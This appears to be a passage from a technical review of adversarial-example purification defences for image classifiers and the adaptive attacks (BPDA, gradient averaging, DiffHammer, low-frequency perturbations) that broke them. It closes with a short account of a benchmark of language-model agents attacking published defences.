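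Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, a purifier that is not attack-agnostic because it was trained on FGSM images. They included the purifier in the loss, and their usual ℓ2 attack succeeded on every image. With the purifier in place, the average length of the perturbation rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Purification moved the attacked images further from the originals, raising the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

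They concluded that a grey-box attacker, who lacks the defence's exact weights, can still build a copy of the defence and attack that, which works better than attacking an ordinary network. Someone with similar photographs could copy the STL by learning a set of filters from them and retraining a classifier on the rebuilt images. How well images made by attacking this copy would fool the original STL is unknown, and it can't be inferred from Sun and colleagues' tests with an ordinary network.

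### Quilting, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness but came without proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. Three of the seven were purifiers.

The first was a set of input transformations by Guo and colleagues, the strongest of which kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations with a relative ℓ2 size of 0.01. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure and then chose an attack for each transformation. They averaged gradients with EOT for random cropping, used BPDA with the identity for JPEG compression and reduced brightness levels, and combined the two methods for total variation minimization and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every attacked image received the wrong label that the attackers had chosen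 for it. Guo and colleagues had said their defences worked partly because attackers did not know the random choices, but an attacker who averages gradients needs to know only the distribution of those choices. Athalye and colleagues concede that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

PixelDefend dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole system, because gradients vanish across so many successive predictions and calculating them takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which skips those predictions on the backward pass, to reduce accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

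Defense-GAN was the only purifier that partly withstood the new attacks. Its designers had attacked it by unrolling the search for the generated image that best matches the input. With no limit on the perturbation, their attack fooled the most vulnerable version on 30% of images and the strongest version on fewer than 5%. An attack without that limit should always succeed, so the gradients it used were evidently faulty.

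Athalye and colleagues first supposed that Defense-GAN projects perfectly, and looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. They minimized

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z)),

where G is the generator, x the clean digit and c a constant that balances closeness against a wrong label. This search found a misclassified digit near every clean one. On average it was only 1.46 times as far away as the adversarial examples for the bare classifier. Even a perfect projection would therefore offer no protection at this distance.

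Images that would have defeated an ideal version of Defense-GAN failed against the real one, because its search is imperfect and often settles on a different generated digit. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%, using perturbations of up to 0.0051 on their scale, or an ℓ2 length of about 4.0. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average length of 1.45. It is unclear whether the remaining accuracy is a benefit of the noisy search or whether BPDA is a poor attack on a purifier whose output depends on random starting points.

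### Purifiers that had already faced adaptive attacks

After 2018, most designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence. They sent their results to all the designers. One group never replied, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Three of the thirteen defences are closely related to sparse coding.

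The robust sparse Fourier transform is a purifier much like the compressive-sensing defence of Gupta and colleagues. It describes an image as a sum of waves, keeps only the k largest coefficients and rebuilds the image from them. The classifier trains on the rebuilt images. The defence is meant to resist attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, and its designers claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this from the start, since changing 25 pixels can make a person read a different digit.

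This was one of the few cases where the designers had not tried an adaptive attack. They had computed adversarial images on an undefended classifier and cleaned them afterwards, which is also how Sun and colleagues ran their main tests. Tramèr and colleagues found that the whole sparse projection was differentiable once they rewrote it in a suitable software library, so they ran an existing attack on the projection and the retrained classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, against 15 for a network with no defence, so the defence gave no measurable protection against it.

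ME-Net treats an image as a matrix. It deletes a large share of the pixels at random and fills them in by assuming that the matrix has low rank, meaning that the image is close to a sum of a few simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. One version minimizes the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of these patterns and the matrix equivalent of the absolute-value penalty in sparse coding. ME-Net trains the classifier on many such reconstructions of each image.

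ME-Net's designers had also tested it thoroughly, with black-box attacks, BPDA and two attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that none of these attacks averaged the gradient over ME-Net's random deletions at each step. The designers had instead restarted the attack many times, but each restart still followed a noisy gradient. Averaging over 40 random deletions per step gave the results below, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

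| Version of ME-Net | BPDA, as in the original evaluation | BPDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same network with adversarial training and no ME-Net keeps over 40% accuracy, so adding the purifier made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the training caused this, because the designers generated the training examples using BPDA without averaging.

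ME-Net's designers devised two attacks, one of which found a perturbation for the rebuilt image and added it to the original. This attack did significantly worse than plain BPDA. The first attack on the STL in Sun and colleagues' appendix seems to have worked in a similar way.

Some of ME-Net's robustness was real, though. Tramèr and colleagues removed the purifier and attacked the classifier alone, and could not get its accuracy below 10%, where an ordinary network would be at zero. Training on damaged and rebuilt images had apparently made the network itself a little more robust. Tramèr and colleagues also found that one of the two reconstruction methods barely reconstructed anything and returned roughly the same image with pixels missing. The classifier retrained for the STL would be worth testing without the layer too, since retraining could be responsible for some of the robustness that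 Sun and colleagues attribute to the projection.

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), the defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, changes the classifier and is not a purifier. Its output jumps whenever a different set of outputs survives, and its designers intended these jumps to make gradients useless. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they claimed 13.1% accuracy with standard training and 50.0% with adversarial training. (Pintor and colleagues' later case study started from 67%, so it presumably used a different model or setting.)

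Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's scores along a line away from an image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the image. A gradient describes only the flat stretch where it is computed, so they estimated the average slope over a wider region from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% with standard training and 0.16% with adversarial training. D3 and the sign front end have similar jumps, but nobody seems to have tried averaging on this scale against either.

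The k-WTA evaluation used transfer attacks from a separately trained copy as its strongest black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues object that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Transfer attacks alone were enough to break MagNet, but a defence that survives them may still be weak.

Another of the thirteen defences, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images before classifying it. In their adaptive attack, its designers averaged the finished perturbations from several failed attempts instead of averaging the gradients at each step. They reported about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending and got 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

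### Better gradients for diffusion purifiers

DiffPure seemed to have avoided these mistakes. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on DiffPure with gradients computed through the entire purifier and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept 47% accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues.

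The gradient was difficult to compute because unrolling dozens of denoising steps takes an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a way around this. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. They computed gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer steps, which fits in memory, and used them to attack the full version. They also replaced AutoAttack with 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. The table shows how each change affected DiffPure's accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.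 The first figure is the one Nie and colleagues reported.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Short version of the purifier | 63.6% | 46.8% |

Improving the attack alone did not lower DiffPure's robust accuracy, and improving the gradients alone lowered it by only seven points. Improving both lowered it by 24 points. Someone who had improved only one of them might reasonably have concluded that DiffPure was sound.

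Lee and Kim also tested other defences that do extra computation on each input, two of which don't use diffusion. ADP is an early purifier similar to diffusion. DISCO rebuilds an image with a network that predicts each pixel's colour from nearby features. For each defence, the table compares BPDA with the best attack that used its gradients.

| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the defence |
|---|---|---|
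| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

BPDA had been the strongest adaptive attack in the original papers on ADP, GDMP and DISCO. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation of why BPDA is poorly suited to diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, so BPDA can reasonably approximate them as the identity. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation no longer holds.

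DISCO's result is the most relevant to the STL, whose 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also measured with BPDA. DISCO's accuracy fell from 47% to zero when the attacker switched gradients, so a single BPDA result is weak evidence that a purifier is robust. The STL's accuracy would not necessarily fall in the same way, since the identity function can approximate the STL well.

SODEF, which solves a differential equation for each input, fell from 57.8% to 49.3% accuracy when attacked with better gradients. The underlying network scored 53.7% without SODEF, so the defence had made it easier to attack. That network was presumably adversarially trained, since an ordinary one would score close to zero.

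Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaging, using exact gradients through the whole defence if memory allows and through a shortened version of it if not. They say this generally follows Croce and others' advice for defences that adapt to each input at test time. The STL is one of these defences.

Lee and Kim were promoting their own purifier, which is a reason to look for confirmation of their result. *ADBM* (2024) confirms it, although that paper also proposes a rival purifier. Its evaluation used PGD with the full gradient, recomputing intermediate results to save memory, and many random draws. DiffPure scored 45.8% with 100 denoising steps, within about a point of Lee and Kim's figure. That puts DiffPure level with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which is several years older.

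### How much of the robustness is chance

The same evaluation hints that randomness was protecting DiffPure. With a denoiser that normally adds no fresh noise along the way, accuracy on clean images rose from 90.5% to 93.5%, but accuracy under attack fell from 45.8% to 41.2%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests this more directly by letting the attacker know the random draws in advance. Diffusion purifiers then had little ability to remove adversarial perturbations, and the paper concludes that they depend on randomness to avoid the attack. No real attacker would have this knowledge, so the test does not measure practical security, but it is evidence against the theory that purification works by returning an image to where natural images lie.

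*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add little noise are especially vulnerable, since gradients are easier to compute through a short denoising process. With a lot of noise, accuracy is poor even on clean images. A moderate amount gave the best accuracy under attack.

An attacker can also retry against a defence that depends on chance. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a login system, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a particular attacked image gets the right label 90% of the time after purification. A test that purifies the image once will usually count it as safe, but the chance of getting the right label ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

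Wang and colleagues therefore report both the average accuracy over repeated purifications and the share of images still classified correctly after every one. They also object to averaging gradients. If half of the random draws are vulnerable to one perturbation and half to a quite different one, the two gradients can cancel, and the attack fools neither half. Their attack, DiffHammer, searches for the largest group of draws that share a weakness and gives it more weight. The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size.

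| Attack | Average accuracy | Correct on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| BPDA | 76.3% | 40.8% |
| PGD with averaging | 69.8% | 41.0% |
| DiffHammer | 66.6% | 35.2% |

The fall from 91% to 35% overstates the attack's effect. Even with no attack, DiffPure mislabels nearly a quarter of clean images at least once, so about 14 of those 56 points come from its own randomness. The choice of attack matters less here than the choice of measure. DiffHammer lowers DiffPure's accuracy by three points more than ordinary PGD does on the average, and by six points more on repeated attempts. Under DiffHammer, switching from the average to repeated attempts lowers the measured accuracy by 31 points.

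Another purifier in this test works more like the STL. It adjusts each image by optimization until the image is likely under a diffusion model. Its average accuracy was 69.6% under BPDA but 40.6% under PGD, so the kind of gradient again made a large difference.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined the code of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers and found errors in all of them. Some attacks averaged over too few random draws. Others ran the network at slightly different diffusion times on the forward and backward passes because of rounding. For purifiers that use the attacked image to guide denoising, earlier code ignored the gradient through this guidance. They also report that DiffHammer's code implemented Lee and Kim's shortened gradient incorrectly.

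With these errors fixed and up to 128 random draws per step, robustness over repeated purifications fell below 17.19%. Lee and Kim had recommended PGD over AutoAttack, but Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack with correct gradients beat earlier attacks by a wide margin, even when they purified each image only once. They also report that specialized methods such as DiffAttack and DiffHammer made the optimization worse. Wang and colleagues had claimed the opposite for DiffHammer. The two groups used different gradient code, so which claim holds depends on whose code is right.

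Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem that attacks through the purifier in effect target the diffusion model and push it to produce adversarial images. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it treats the model's weights as if they depended on the input, although an attack never changes them. It amounts to the observation that changing the purifier's input changes its output. This explains why projection onto natural images is no safeguard when a neural network does the projecting, but the evidence that attacks succeed comes from the experiments.

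### Voting, smooth perturbations and deterministic purifiers

One remedy for repeated attempts is to purify each image several times and take the most common label. An attacker then has to make most of the random purifications fail, not just one. If each purification has a 90% chance of leading to the right label, the vote is almost always right. Kassis and colleagues found that voting gave diffusion purifiers partial robustness to perturbations with a fixed norm.

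They did this with low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together, using a method adapted from attacks on image watermarks. Large changes to single pixels tend to disappear in the added noise, but smooth changes affect many pixels and resemble real image content. They report that this attack reduces accuracy with diffusion purifiers to about 0%, even with voting. *TARO* (2026) repeats the attack on CIFAR-10 and reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure and for a one-step denoising purifier.

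These zeros are not directly comparable with the earlier results at 8/255. The attack limits changes to the image by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a fixed ℓ∞ budget, so some of the drop may come from larger perturbations. The attack still matters for the STL because smooth filters do little to block low-frequency perturbations.

*TARO* also proposes a purifier and reports that it is much more robust to the same attack, even when the adversarial images are generated using the DiffPure version. No independent test accompanies this claim. The DiffPure paper also reported good results against the best attack it had, and a better one appeared about a year later.

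Another response is to remove the randomness. Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE to be deterministic, so it returns the same result every time an attacker submits the same image. Evaluators then don't need to average over random choices, and chance can't inflate the measured accuracy. But removing randomness makes a purifier easier to test, not necessarily harder to attack. Attacks that used gradients broke both APE-GAN and DISCO, which are also deterministic.

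### Attacks by AI agents

Re-evaluations are rare partly because they take a lot of skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues set out to measure how well language models could now carry out such attacks.

Carlini and colleagues' benchmark contains homework-style defences and the code of real published defences. Their strongest agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke fewer exercises (54%) but more real defences (21%), so success on the exercises did not predict success on research code. They take the gap between exercises and real defences as a measure of how much harder real code is to attack.

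Those results are from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do today, since language models have improved a great deal. Even an agent that succeeds against only 21% of real defences could be an inexpensive first test for the many published defences that no one has attacked again. One working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but an agent's failure would be almost no evidence of robustness, because agents fail against most real defences.
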